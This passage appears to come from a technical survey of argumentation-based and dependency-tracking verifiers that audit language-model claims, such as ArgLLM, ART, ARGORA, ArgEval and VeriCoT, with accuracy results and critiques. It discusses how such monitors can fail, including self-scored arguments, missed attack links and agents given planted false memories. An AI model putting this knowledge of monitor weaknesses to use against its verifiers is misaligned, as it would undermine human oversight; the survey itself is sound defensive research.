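| 0.50 (neutral) | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.15 | 0.575 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.15 | 0.745 |

Freedman and colleagues report a strength of 0.75, which implies a base score of about 0.70. That base score would have made the claim count as true without any arguments, and the two arguments together raised its strength by less than 0.05. The attacking argument would have had to outscore the supporting one by about 0.29 to overturn the verdict. With a neutral base score, any lead is enough, so the verdict from a tree with only two arguments shows only which one the model scored higher.

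### Contesting a verdict

A user who disagrees with a verdict can change a score or add an argument, and the formula recomputes the result. In another published example, the system wrongly labeled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. The user spotted a fallacy in that argument and lowered its score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true. For instance, if the supporting argument had scored 0.7 and the claim had a neutral base score, the claim's strength would have risen from 0.40 to 0.60.

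Adding an argument can have the same effect. Suppose the claim "Pump 2 ran all March" has a neutral base score of 0.5. The log supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the meter reading attacks it with a strength of 0.9, so the claim's strength is 0.45. A technician then adds the argument that the meter was disconnected, with a score of 0.6. This attacks the meter reading and reduces its strength to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.36, which raises the claim's strength to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.36) = 0.72.

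Freedman and colleagues call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The technician's argument is pro, because it attacks an attacker. They prove that DF-QuAD has two properties:

- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never raises it.
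- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

Arguing with a chatbot offers no such guarantee, since the model may ignore an objection or respond to it unpredictably. But the guarantee covers only the direction of any change. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is also 1, so lowering the other attackers' scores has no effect. Another formula, the quadratic energy model, guarantees an actual change except at extreme scores and had almost the same accuracy in the experiments.

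Both formulas treat good and bad corrections the same way. If a user lowers the score of a sound objection to a false claim, the claim moves closer to acceptance. An audit record should therefore include who changed a score and why.

### Accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested seven main models, including Mixtral, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on three sets of 500 claims they adapted from existing question sets. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. Half the claims in each set are true, so guessing would score about 50%. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven models.

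| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Ask for a confidence score | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain-of-thought (step-by-step) prompting | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| ArgLLM, neutral base score, two arguments | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| ArgLLM, neutral base score, six arguments | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| ArgLLM, estimated base score, two arguments | 74% | 66% | 58% |
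| ArgLLM, estimated base score, six arguments | 73% | 65% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably to chain-of-thought prompting. The versions with an estimated base score do so on the first two sets but fall about four points behind on the medical claims.

The arguments themselves seem to contribute little to accuracy. An ArgLLM with an estimated base score starts from the model's confidence in the claim and adjusts it using the arguments. On average, this adjustment changed accuracy by about a point compared with using the confidence score alone. When the verdict depended only on the arguments, average accuracy was about five to seven points lower than with direct questioning.

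The researchers also tried a larger model, GPT-4o, on the medical claims. Direct questioning and chain-of-thought prompting both scored 0.85, and the best ArgLLM version scored 0.83, a difference of ten claims out of 500. With a neutral base score, GPT-4o reached at most 0.76. Freedman and colleagues suggest that even powerful models may have limited ability to write and score arguments without special training.

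### What the graph explains

Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, describe explanations of this kind as "faithful by construction". That is correct for the verdict, which follows from the stored arguments, links and scores and which an auditor can recompute with a calculator. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting doesn't guarantee that the final answer follows from the written steps.

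But the graph doesn't necessarily show why the model believes a claim. The instructions ask for an argument on each side, so the model may write a supporting argument that has no influence on its own answer. It may also rely on reasoning it never writes down. The scores come without reasons, and in the Kepler example the claim's base score of about 0.70 was enough by itself to decide the verdict. When asked directly, the model had given the opposite answer, and nothing in the graph explains the difference.

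This may not matter much for a monitor if the arguments are good, because an auditor can judge an argument without knowing what the model believes. The bigger problem is that a single model supplies the arguments and all the scores, using no outside source. If the model assigns high confidence to a false claim, it can write a plausible argument for that claim and score the argument highly. BeliefBank had a similar weakness, because its repairs depended on the confidence of the model that made the errors.

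### Comparing arguments and removing links

Two systems from January 2026 try to improve on this design. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *ART* that scores are hard to compare when a model scores each argument separately. In ART, a judge model compares each supporting argument with each attacking one and picks the more persuasive. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns the results into ratings. For example, an argument rated 0.8 should beat one rated 0.2 in 80% of comparisons. ART averages these ratings with the original scores, then applies a version of DF-QuAD.

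With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, ART was more accurate than ArgLLM in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. But Llama 3.3 70B did better without either system than when it both wrote and judged the arguments.

| Method, with Llama 3.3 70B | MedClaim | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 76.0% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 74.3% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
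| ArgLLM | 67.7% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| ART | 69.0% | 75.8% | 79.4% |

Smaller models often did better with ART than with direct questioning, but the comparison gave ART an advantage because the 70B model judged their arguments. Adding a second level of arguments reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B to between 56% and 63%. The judge picks the more persuasive argument, which may not be the more accurate one.

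*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to find which arguments decided the outcome. Several copies of a model act as experts and propose answers, and the system builds a separate tree of arguments for each answer. It then removes one link at a time and recomputes the answer's strength. In the Kepler example, with a base score of 0.70, removing the supporting argument would lower the claim's strength from 0.745 to 0.21, and removing the attacking argument would raise it to 0.955. The two arguments nearly cancel out, but while the attacking argument is present, the verdict depends on the supporting one.

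ARGORA also filters out arguments that are too similar to ones it already has. DF-QuAD treats every argument as separate evidence, so ten paraphrases of one weak argument with a strength of 0.3 would have a combined strength of about 0.97. A filter for similar wording would still miss two differently worded arguments that rely on the same source.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations show only how the system reached its decision, not whether the decision is right. They therefore add a judge model that receives a summary of the discussion but not the graph. If the judge selects a different answer with enough confidence, ARGORA looks for a link whose removal would change the graph's answer to match.

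ARGORA removes an argument in which nobody has found a fault, much as Doyle's backtracker resolves a contradiction by adding a justification that nobody gave. ARGORA's report records such overrides, so an auditor can find them. In the experiments with DF-QuAD, they changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

ARGORA, using three copies of GPT-4o mini, answered 88.2% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, compared with 82.4% for a majority vote among three runs with similar instructions. On MedQA it scored 81.6%, slightly below the 82.2% for a majority vote among three direct answers.

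### Corrections that carry over to other cases

A correction to an ArgLLM affects only one tree. When a similar claim comes up later, the model writes new arguments and may repeat the mistake. In March 2026, Dejl and colleagues introduced ArgEval, a system in which a correction can also improve later decisions. They call this property global contestability.

ArgEval uses policy documents to build a general argument tree for each possible decision. Each argument has a condition for when it applies, such as an age range. For a new case, a language model extracts the relevant facts, a program removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD computes the result. Since every case uses the same trees, a correction to an argument carries over to every case where that argument applies.

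The researchers tested ArgEval on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, using four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 fictional patients. In one case, a version of ArgEval with moderate accuracy ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. The researchers adjusted the scores in the radiotherapy tree and clarified two descriptions that the model used to extract facts about surgery. Across all patients, the share of recommendations that matched the expected labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

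This is a large gain from correcting one case, but the test made it easier for corrections to carry over. The patients covered every combination of five characteristics, and a third of them had a tumor in the thalamus, the location that had caused the error about surgery. The scoring was also lenient, because a strength just below 0.5 matched both "not recommended" and "maybe recommended". The correction moved the radiotherapy score in the original case to just below 0.5.

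The same language model also matched 87.8% of the labels when the researchers asked it to score each treatment directly. The correction therefore made ArgEval as accurate as direct questioning, with a decision process that a clinician can inspect and edit. ArgEval also needed far less computation than an adapted ArgLLM, with about 1.2 million input tokens (small units of text) compared with 80 million. Because the trees are shared, a bad correction spreads as easily as a good one, so a monitor of this kind should probably test each change on past cases before adopting it.

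### Errors in support and attack links

The formula does not check whether each link is correctly labelled as support or attack. If someone entered the supporting argument in the Kepler example as an attack, the combined attack would be 0.955 and the claim's strength would fall from 0.745 to about 0.03. Under the contestability guarantees, raising this argument's score would then lower the strength of the claim it actually supports.

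An ArgLLM partly avoids this problem by prompting for a supporting argument and recording the answer as support, although nothing checks that the argument supports the claim. A monitor that reads existing text has to identify the links itself. The difficulty of this depends on how much of the structure it is already given.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an argument from a debate website is for or against a given thesis | GPT-5.2 | 91.9% accuracy |
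| Decide whether a sentence is for a thesis, against it or not an argument | GPT-5.2 | 78.0% accuracy |
| Find support links between statements in student essays | Gemini 2.5 | F1 of about 0.63 |
| Find attack links in the same essays | Gemini 2.5 | F1 of 0.427 at best |

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) found that the models tested had trouble with implicit criticism and that their answers could change with the wording of the instructions. Combining answers to differently worded instructions and using the models' confidence typically improved the results by two to eight percentage points.

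*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) reports the essay results. For each pair of statements from the same paragraph, the model classifies the first as supporting the second, attacking it or having no direct link to it. Only 42 of the 2,407 test pairs were attacks, so the figure for attacks is imprecise. Still, missed attacks are a serious problem for a monitor, because the attacked claims will look stronger than they are.

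Baba and Chudziak also had copies of the model debate the links before a stronger model decided. Debating every pair corrected 249 answers but made 236 others wrong or worse. Debating only the 14% of pairs where the first answer was uncertain worked better, improving 84 answers and worsening 48.

Another option is to have a language model check the finished graph. The same researchers, Bąba and Chudziak, tested this in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (October 2026). They planted structural defects, including missing fields, references to nonexistent items and circular support, in graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash detected between 96% and 100% of each type of defect in at least one of three attempts.

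However, the model flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs as defective, and for about 6% of them it gave different verdicts on identical input. It flagged some graphs because it mistook an exception that blocks an argument for a reason that supports it. An ordinary program found all the planted defects without any false alarms, in about a millisecond per graph.

Bąba and Chudziak recommend using such programs for every property they can check exactly, and language models only for the rest. But a program cannot check whether one sentence really attacks another, and this experiment didn't test how well a language model can. They also note that existing systems like ArgLLM never check their base scores or the types of their links.

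### The comparison of November 2026

The results so far come from different models and tasks. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) compared several argumentation methods using the recent model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that none was best on every task. In one group of tasks, the model had to identify the outcome of a debate or discussion, such as which side won or whether a reply changed someone's mind.

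| Method | Accuracy on 2,186 debate questions |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one level of arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two levels of arguments | 64.6% |
| Direct question | 74.4% |
| Majority vote among five answers | 76.4% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels of arguments | 78.4% |

ArgLLM was at a disadvantage here because it used a neutral base score, which had also performed poorly in the original experiments. Qnt-Arg, the researchers' method, writes arguments from the perspectives of the actual speakers and scores each argument separately from its link. It takes the claim's base score from a second model designed to make decisions. That model alone reached 77.0%, so the arguments added 1.4 points.

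The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. When its confidence was at least 80%, they corrected 25 errors but introduced 33 new ones. This and the results on essay links suggest that a monitor should consult arguments mainly for uncertain claims. Results on these tasks are only indirect evidence about checking facts, because the winning side of a debate may be wrong.

In the other tasks, models had to verify facts using passages from the web. ArgRAG, which builds scored arguments from such passages, was less accurate than giving the passages directly to the language model. With ten passages per question, ArgRAG scored 68.7%, 62.3% and 79.5% on three datasets, compared with 78.2%, 78.0% and 83.0% for the direct method.

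Han and colleagues did better with Qlt-Arg, which computes a grounded extension of the passages and shows the language model which passages are in it. When two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but according to the body of the same article, vomiting caused the tear. The body text had the higher credibility score, so the headline dropped out of the extension, and the model correctly answered "no".

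On the dataset that included this question, Qlt-Arg raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%. On the other two datasets, it helped only when the researchers limited it to questions where the extension left out at least one passage. With ten passages, the extension contained all of them in 73% to 94% of questions, depending on the dataset. In those cases it gave the model no information about which passages to prefer.

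Qlt-Arg also does not create an attack between contradictory passages with equal credibility scores, so the extension can contain both. If the two attacked each other, the grounded extension would leave both out unless another accepted passage attacked only one of them. That would be safer for a monitor, which should not accept two contradictory passages together.

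## A verifier that tracks what a conversation still supports (2026)

The verifier that He and colleagues introduced in May 2026 handles conflicts more strictly than Qlt-Arg. As soon as it records that one claim attacks another, it stops counting the attacked claim as supported, so the two can never be supported together. It also records what each claim in a conversation depends on, as truth maintenance systems do. When a language model produces its next statement, the verifier checks whether everything that statement depends on is still supported.

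### The dependency map and the acceptance rule

A translator reads each utterance and assigns it one or more of eight operations.

| Operation | What the speaker does | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | reports a fact | adds an active claim |
| Hypothesize | proposes an explanation or a plan | adds an active claim and links it to its reasons |
| Support | gives evidence for a claim | adds the evidence to the claim's reasons |
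| Undermine | gives evidence against a claim | adds an attack and makes the claim "weakened" |
| Revise | retracts or contradicts a claim | makes the claim "abandoned" |
| Resolve | confirms a claim or makes a decision | makes the claim "resolved" |
| Expand awareness | brings up a new possibility | adds it without asserting it |
| Question | asks something | adds an open question |

The engine applies these operations to a dependency map, which has a separate record for each assertion. Active and resolved records are in good standing, and weakened and abandoned ones are not. The map also stores who has committed to what and which situations the speakers still consider possible, but the check on a new statement uses only the standing of records and the links between them. It works as follows:

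1. Take the record that makes the same claim as the new statement. If there is none, reject the statement.
2. Follow the links from that record to everything it rests on, directly or through other records.
3. Accept the statement if all these records, including the first, are in good standing. Otherwise reject it.

The engine accepts a statement linked to a record α exactly when α and everything it rests on are in good standing (Dep\*(α) ⊆ S). He and colleagues call such a statement "grounded".

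A grounded statement can still be false. In one of two test conversations the researchers wrote, three engineers investigating an outage at first suspect that a failing data store caused the login errors, when in fact a login bug was overloading the data store. A model that repeated the wrong explanation at that point would have passed the check, because a hypothesis is active as soon as someone proposes it.

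The retraction query follows the same links in reverse. Given a premise, it lists every record that depends on that premise, directly or indirectly. The query doesn't change the map, so a user can also ask what would happen if a premise failed. But this means a claim may still be labeled "active" after one of its premises has failed, so an auditor has to run the check and can't rely on the label alone.

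Both procedures visit each record and each link at most once, so their running time grows at most linearly with the size of the map, and neither calls a language model. Updating the map can take longer. The outage conversation has 15 yes-or-no propositions, which give up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible situations to track. The proof that updates take polynomial time counts these situations as part of the input and assumes at most 12 speakers and no cycles of attacks.

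He and colleagues also prove that no record in good standing is the target of a recorded attack. The records in good standing are therefore conflict-free in Dung's sense, even after a retraction. But the engine achieves this by letting every attack succeed. In the pump example, if the translator records the conflict between the log entry C and the meter reading D, whichever came up first loses its standing, much as in AGM revision. If the translator misses the conflict, both remain in good standing and the theorem still holds.

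### A decision about editing software

In the other test conversation, a team wants to let several users edit a document at once and has six weeks to do it. Alice leads the product, Bob is a backend engineer and Carol is a frontend engineer.

Bob says that writing the software from scratch in that time would be too risky, which weakens the case for both established methods of doing so. The engine links these objections to the deadline. Carol then suggests existing libraries, including Yjs. Yjs could let users' devices exchange edits directly, but Bob objects that this would make access hard to control. Carol proposes sending the edits through a central server instead, and Bob agrees that this would work.

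Bob is still concerned that Yjs keeps the history of every edit, which could grow to 10 to 50 times the size of the document's content, and that replacing Yjs later would take six months. Alice chooses Yjs with a central server anyway, assuming that documents are short, that people edit them in brief bursts, and that nobody has confirmed a plan for long-running documents in the second quarter. Bob records his dissent.

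A week later, the company confirms the long-running documents. The retraction query for the third assumption returns one record, Alice's decision. The objections to writing the software from scratch are unaffected, because they depend on the deadline. The team knows which decision to reopen and can do so without repeating the whole discussion.

But this result depends heavily on the translation. Bob's concern about edit histories applies to Yjs with or without a central server. The reference translation, which the researchers wrote themselves, records it only as an attack on the version without a server, which the team had already set aside. When Bob says Yjs is probably fine for current use but the long-running documents would be a problem, the translation records the first half as support for the version with a server and the second half as an attack on the version without one.

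If the translation had recorded the attack against the server version, that proposal would have become weakened. The rules would then have blocked Alice's decision, because "resolve" applies only to a claim in good standing with no recorded attack. The proofs don't determine which version Bob objected to.

### Differences from Doyle's system

The verifier requires every reason on a record to hold, whereas in Doyle's system a claim with two justifications survives the loss of either one. In the pump example, if the translator enters the running time C and the invoice F as reasons on one record for the output figure E, E fails as soon as the log turns out to be unreliable. To show that either reason is enough, the translator has to create two records for E, one based on C and the other on F. The new statement then has to be linked to the right record, because the check covers only one record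 and its chain.

Additional support can make a claim more likely to fail the check if it brings new requirements. The proposal to use the server version of Yjs was first supported by three reasons. It fit the team's editor, it supported offline editing, and the team already had servers. Bob's remark that it was probably fine for current use added two requirements, that documents stay short and that people edit in bursts. If documents grew longer, the proposal would fail the check even though the first three reasons still held.

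Under the strict all-reasons rule, a link the translator adds by mistake can only cause an unnecessary rejection, whereas in the AutoResearch ledger it could keep an unsupported sentence approved. A missing link is dangerous in both systems.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, a memory for AI agents that comes closer to Doyle's rule. For each proposed link, StateGraph checks whether the dependent claim would still hold if the premise failed. It later withdraws the claim only if the link is strict and no independent support remains. On 50 cases that the researchers wrote, it found affected claims and actions better than their reimplementation of a rival system, by 6.9 F1 points for effects one step away and 26.0 points for effects at least three steps away. StateGraph therefore handles alternative reasons better, but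 it relies on more judgments about what the text means.

Two other differences from Doyle's system would matter to an auditor.

| Situation | Doyle's system | The 2026 verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims support only each other | both go OUT | both can pass |
| An objection turns out to be wrong | the claim can come back IN automatically | the old record never regains its standing |

The outage conversation contains a circle of this kind. The engineers attribute the overloaded data store to a storm of repeated login attempts. When they accept this explanation, the engine also makes the earlier claim about repeated attempts rest on it, so each claim is in the other's chain. Both claims also have outside evidence, but the rule doesn't require any.

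When an objection is withdrawn, for example because the meter turns out to have been disconnected, Doyle's system can restore the log entry by itself. In the newer verifier, someone has to assert the entry again, which creates a new record.

### Results on three benchmarks

He and colleagues tested whether the map helps language models answer questions. They compared it with retrieval, which searches the text for passages similar to the question and gives those to the model. The five models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 12B. The ranges below run from the lowest model score to the highest, and the BEAM figures are averages over all five models.

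| Benchmark | What the score covers | Retrieval | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA | first two edits all answered correctly | 0.36–0.51 | 0.51–0.63 |
| ReviseQA | all seven edits answered correctly | 0.12–0.28 | 0.16–0.35 |
| Fact consolidation | questions that need one fact | 0.46–0.95 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Fact consolidation | questions that need several linked facts | 0.04–0.13 | 0.64–0.74 |
| BEAM | the conversation revised a premise | 0.202 | 0.249 |
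| BEAM | every premise still stands | 0.353 | 0.347 |

ReviseQA contains 930 logic problems. In each problem, the premises change seven times, and the model has to judge the same conclusion after every change. The verifier helped all five models, but even the best answered all seven versions correctly in only about a third of the problems. The map identifies which premises still hold, but the language model has to work out what follows from them.

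Fact consolidation, part of a benchmark called MemoryAgentBench, gives the model a long list of numbered facts, and later facts replace 35% to 40% of them. A control experiment helps explain the large gains. When ordinary retrieval searched only the current facts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on single-fact questions rose from 0.708 to 0.980, so removing outdated facts was enough for those questions. On questions that needed several facts, accuracy rose only from 0.065 to 0.228, but it reached 0.715 when the system also followed links from the names in the question to related facts. Most of the gain on these questions therefore came from a better way of selecting facts.

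The main version of this test also made the translation easy, because a program read the facts using 37 handwritten sentence patterns and the numbering showed which fact was newer. When GPT-4o translated the two shorter lists instead, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points for the three models tested.

BEAM is closer to real use. It has 20 long conversations on open topics, with 20 questions each, and GPT-4o built the whole map from the text. The verifier's advantage was small and appeared only on questions where the conversation had revised a premise. It was statistically significant there for three of the five models. The map determined which questions belonged in that group, so translation errors could also have put questions in the wrong one.

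These experiments show that the map can improve a model's answers, but none measures how often the verifier accepts bad claims or rejects good ones. The models are also old, dating from 2024 to May 2025, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4, served only as a translator. Current models may gain less from the map, though they may also translate better.

### What the engine adds

In another test, the researchers gave the engine the correct links and had it find which steps of an investigation depended on a withdrawn step. The test used 64 scenarios from RECON, a benchmark built on long case files. A search that went only one link away found the exact set of affected steps in 13 scenarios, and the full retraction query found it in all 64. This mainly confirms that the program works, because the benchmark's correct answers are exactly the steps reachable by following the links.

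GPT-4o did almost as well without the engine. Given only the relevant chain, about 550 tokens long, it found the affected steps in all 64 scenarios. Given the full record of about 51,000 tokens, it was right in 61 and included one extra step in each of the other three.

The engine therefore adds little accuracy on this task, even compared with a model from 2024. Its main benefits are that it is consistent, cheap to run and easy to audit. It always gives the same answer for the same map, which a language model may not do. A query on these scenarios took 0.4 microseconds, whereas one GPT-4o call with the full record cost about $0.13. The engine's answers come from stored links, so an auditor can recheck them with a few lines of code.

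In separate timing tests, a retraction query took between 0.25 and 0.46 microseconds for conversations of 13 to 2,000 turns. These tests used artificial maps in which a retraction affected fewer than one other record on average, so denser maps would take longer. Translation takes most of the computation, so the engine's speed hardly affects the total. The GPT-4o translator used 96,600 tokens to translate a list of facts that was about 6,000 tokens long. Giving the model the whole list with every question would use more tokens than that only after about 16 questions.

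An engine may improve accuracy more when a model would otherwise judge each step separately. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered the results by rating, when the user asks to be near the airport instead. The rating requirement hasn't changed, so a model that checks the rating step alone wrongly keeps that step's results, which came from hotels in the old location. In Chowdhury's system, the model classifies the user's request once, and a program works out which steps it affects. This matched the best possible choice for every model tested.

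### The translator's errors

He and colleagues measured how well four models assigned the eight operations in the outage conversation. In the best setup, the models received full definitions and summaries of the current map. An exact match means the model chose exactly the right set of operations for a turn. The key shifts are four turns where a claim's standing changes or a new possibility comes up.

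| Translator | F1, all 13 turns | Exact match, all turns | F1, key shifts | Exact match, key shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.91 | 63% | 0.83 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 52% | 0.74 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 32% | 0.56 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.59 | 29% | 0.47 | 0% |

The most accurate translator overall made at least one error on more than a third of the turns. No model got more than half of the key shifts exactly right overall, and these are the turns where an error is most likely to change a later verdict. Claude Sonnet 4 got 75% of the key shifts exactly right in the conversation about editing software, but that conversation had only four of them. The figures are too imprecise to predict performance on other conversations.

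These scores also cover only the type of operation. A translator that correctly labeled Bob's objection as "undermine" would get full credit even if it attached the objection to the wrong proposal.

The translator was much more reliable when changes were explicit. In ReviseQA, 4,361 edits removed a premise that the conclusion depended on, and GPT-4o recorded a removal for 4,355 of them. The difficulty seems to lie in ordinary conversation, where people rarely say they are withdrawing a premise.

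The proofs assume that the map is faithful and that the new statement is linked to the record that makes the same claim. The security argument also assumes that an attacker cannot alter the map or the conversation record that the translator reads. Some of the attacks that motivated the verifier plant false memories in an AI agent. To protect against them, an operator would have to keep the verifier's copy of the conversation out of the attacker's reach.

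Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured the harm caused when an agent's memory doesn't link verdicts to what they depend on. Their system, Tether, helps agents decide whether they can publish software and other items that passed an earlier check. The agent's memory might show that a library passed, but somebody may since have revoked a security key that the library depends on. Tether records each verdict with its dependencies and withdraws the verdict if any of them has failed.

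| Memory | Items with a failed dependency that the agent published |
|---|---|
| Separate facts without dependency links | 62% |
| Tether, dependencies stated in a different session from the verdict | 9.4–22.1% |
| Tether, dependencies stated together with the verdict | 0.3% |

In the most favorable case, Tether's translator recovered 99.8% of the true links. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether in that case, but required 32% more checks. Tether's retraction method became at least 30 times less safe when it had to connect information from different sessions.

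Other systems from 2026 have not solved this problem either. *PACMI* (2026), which describes its method as truth maintenance over an agent's written memories, uses annotated links in its benchmark and leaves extracting links from text to future work. *TRACE* (2026) uses language models to find memories that new information has invalidated, and acknowledges that the models may miss some dependencies.

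### How newer models revise their beliefs

A verifier would have less to catch if language models reliably kept track of revisions themselves. In September 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether they do, using 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, database queries and tool use (*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*). In one example, a user who is buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then either accepts or rejects the change. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

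| How the model receives the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4% |
| Several turns, with two clarifications that change nothing | 51.0% |
| Several turns, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| Several turns, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

A rejected change should have no effect on the answer, but it lowered accuracy by 8 points compared with an uninterrupted conversation. Harmless clarifications produced about half as large a drop, so the length of the discussion explains part of the effect. The models also confused what somebody had mentioned with what still applied. In a larger group of ten models, 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content.

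A rejected change lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 19 points, GPT-5.6 Luna's by about 9 and Claude Sonnet 5's by about 3, averaged over the four kinds of task. Newer models are still affected, but some only slightly.

A verifier could help by marking the proposal to buy two bags as abandoned, so that an answer based on it would fail the check. But the translator might make the same mistake and treat the rejected change as accepted, in which case it would abandon the wrong claim. When Chen and colleagues put the task, the proposal and the rejection into a single message, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points.

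*Lost with a Map* (2026) found, across eight models, that both old and updated requirements can remain accessible inside the model and influence what it does, so the models do not simply forget the newer information. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model acknowledges a clarification but still answers based on the interpretation it should have dropped. An acknowledgment such as "understood" is therefore weak evidence that a model has revised its reasoning.

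Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, tested corrections more directly. In one task, the model sees groups of three numbers, each labeled according to whether it fits a hidden rule, and lists the rules that remain possible. A later message corrects one of the labels, which may make a rule the model had rejected possible again. In 60% of cases, Qwen3.5-9B failed to update properly on at least one of three attempts. Longer delays before the correction led to more failures.

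Detailed instructions on how to keep track of the evidence raised the failure rate to 69%. Training reduced it to 8% by rewarding the model for matching the list of rules that a symbolic program had computed. Such a program can therefore be useful even if it never runs as a monitor.

In all these tests a user states a correction, but a model can also make an error that nobody corrects. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that three small models could recognize as wrong when asked about the relevant facts separately. When the models continued writing after such an answer, they retracted it in at most 26% of cases. The verifier would have kept treating the remaining answers as supported, since its map changes only when somebody in the conversation retracts or disputes a claim.

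## VeriCoT, which checks written reasoning step by step (2025)

VeriCoT uses a solver to test every step of a model's written reasoning, so it can catch an error that nobody in the conversation disputes. Feng and colleagues designed it for questions that come with a source text, such as a tax statute or a set of medical abstracts. It checks whether each step follows from the source text, the question, common sense and the earlier steps.

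### How it checks a step

A language model first rewrites the reasoning as a list of self-contained steps. VeriCoT then works through the list and keeps a growing set of established statements, which is empty at the start. It treats each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, which can express statements about every object of a kind or about at least one. If the existing symbols aren't enough, the model adds new ones and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, VeriCoT labels the step "untranslatable".
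2. The SMT solver z3 tests whether the established statements contradict the formula. If they do, VeriCoT labels the step a "contradiction" and leaves it out of the set.
3. The solver tests whether the established statements entail the formula. If they do, the step passes and joins the set.
4. If they do neither, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source text or common sense that would support the step. VeriCoT translates these premises and discards any that contradict the established statements.
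5. If the remaining premises and the established statements together entail the step, it passes, and VeriCoT adds the premises and the step to the set. Otherwise it labels the step "ungrounded".

A trace passes only if every step passes. VeriCoT then lists each premise with its source, so readers can see what they would have to accept. The list resembles one environment in de Kleer's system, since it is enough to support the conclusion, though other sets of premises might also support it.

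Because VeriCoT tests for contradiction first, inconsistent premises would make it reject the rest of a trace instead of approving all of it.

The published algorithm also adds ungrounded steps to the established statements, so a later step can depend on an ungrounded one without getting an error label. The trace still fails as a whole, but an auditor can't assume that the unlabeled steps are confirmed. VeriCoT also never retracts a statement, so if a model writes that pump 2 ran all March and then corrects itself, the correction would count as a contradiction unless the initial rewriting had already removed the mistake.

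### The benefits example

Feng and colleagues explain the method by asking whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. The source text grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent.

| Step | Formula | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | the question |
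| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | common sense: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) |
| Children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. | for every x: if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then Qualifies(x) | the source text's rule for children under 21 |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023. | Qualifies(charlie) | the earlier steps |

According to the paper, VeriCoT would report an inconsistency if the second step had wrongly put Charlie at "at most 15", because the premise about ages contradicts it. This is a mistake, and it also appears in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The premise sets only an upper limit of 18. If Charlie were 10, both the premise and the step would be true, so the solver would find no contradiction. It would find no entailment either, because Charlie could be 17. VeriCoT should therefore look for another premise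 and label the step ungrounded if it finds none.

To get a contradiction, VeriCoT would also need a lower limit on age, such as "a person's age is at least the year minus the birth year, minus one". Charlie would then have to be 17 or 18.

A step labelled a contradiction needs no further check, but a step labelled as missing a premise goes to a language model, which tries to supply one. The model might propose that Charlie has not yet turned 16, which is consistent with everything established so far and entails the false step.

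Another problem is that the last formula leaves out the year. If the model then wrote that Charlie qualifies in 2030, and the translator reused the same formula, the solver would approve the step even though Charlie will be at least 24 by then. It would also label the correct statement, that Charlie does not qualify in 2030, a contradiction. Feng and colleagues call the example simplified, and the real translator may be more precise. Still, both mistakes occur in a four-step argument that experts wrote to explain the method.

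### What the error labels mean
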